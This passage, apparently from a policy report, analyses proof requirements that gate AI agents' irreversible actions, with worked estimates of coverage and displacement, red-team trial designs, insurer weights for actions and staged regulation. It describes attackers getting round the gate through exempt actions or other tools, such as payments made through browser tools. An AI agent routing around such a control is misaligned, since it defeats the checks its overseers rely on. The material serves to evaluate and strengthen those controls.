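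Hatfield-Dodds expects this gap to persist. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that explicitly written software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using unverified systems for that work, and someone will have to deal with the remaining risk. He treats verification as one method among several, which makes sense for the hybrid too, since a 40% reduction would be valuable but would leave most of the risk.

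### When a guarantee encourages people to take more risk

A visible guarantee can change how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a weakness of testing: human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, which would make earlier safety records unreliable. A proof has the same weakness if its model assumes that people won't change their behavior. At the water company, the technician might stop testing the tap water each morning because the doses now come with proofs, and the sensor could then drift unnoticed for weeks.

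The requirement may also lead companies to deploy more agents in sensitive jobs, which is part of the commercial case for proofs. If catastrophic risk is proportional to the number of agents in such jobs, and the requirement removes 39.5% of the risk per agent, deploying 65% more agents would return total risk to about its original level.

Those extra agents would also do useful work, so the company might reasonably accept the trade-off. But it might overestimate how much the guarantee covers when it decides. A finance manager who hears that the assistant is "formally verified" is unlikely to ask which of its actions the proofs cover. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a proof can also create false assurance if the software that translated the rules got their meaning wrong.

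The company could publish the list of exempt actions next to any claim about proofs, so that customers and insurers know which actions the proofs don't cover. It could also check whether new sensor readings and bank statements still fit the model behind the proofs. Ammann describes this check as an added layer of defence. A mismatch would warn staff that a proof's assumptions had failed, and the gate could stop accepting proofs that depend on them.

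### Data that would replace the guesses

Catastrophes are too rare to estimate g and d from, so researchers would have to start with smaller harms and experiments. A trial could measure both for a particular harmful goal. Researchers would build a copy of a company's systems, give red teams the goal and record a hundred successful attacks with no gate in place. If 60 of these include an action the gate would cover, g is 0.6.

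The researchers would then switch the gate on and have equally skilled teams try the same attacks. Suppose the gate stops 56 of the 60 attacks that use gated actions, but 17 of those 56 teams then succeed by another route, which makes d about 0.3. With 61 attacks still succeeding, the requirement has removed 39% of the harm. This net figure is the most useful result because it doesn't depend on getting each factor right. But a red team may have only a few weeks to find another route, and no short trial could reproduce a slow accumulation of influence.

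Records of ordinary losses would give a broader estimate of g. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way for insurers to score agents' actions, with default weights for irreversibility:

| Action | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0 |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email or other external message | 0.80 |
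| Make a committed payment | 0.90 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

Companies should change these defaults when, for example, their backups make an action easier to undo. The weights are judgements, so insurers would need to compare them with actual claims. If many large claims began with an action with a weight of zero, such as a search that leaked customer data, a gate based on irreversibility would have a low g. Claims data would not include uninsured or unnoticed losses.

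Usage data could help once it covers whole tasks. Anthropic's sample of single calls can't show how minor actions combine into something serious. Stein's download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study, and a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool. But Stein's method could help detect whether a proof requirement pushes agents toward other tools. It was part of a trial with British financial authorities that tracked payment tools. If requiring proof for those tools led to a sudden rise in browser tools at the same firms, agents might be making payments through websites instead.

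The best evidence on d would come from introducing the requirement in stages. A regulator could apply it to some firms a year before the rest, then compare total losses in the two groups, including losses through exempt actions. It would also have to check whether fraud increased at the firms without the requirement, because criminals may choose easier victims. The European figures on exempt payments may already reflect displacement.

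Even good data on fraud would be an uncertain guide to catastrophic risk. A thief blocked at one company can try another, and usually wants the easiest money available. A government that wants to damage a particular country's water supply has more time and money, and a reason to keep looking for another way in. Regulators should therefore treat the displacement measured in ordinary fraud as a probable minimum for determined attackers.
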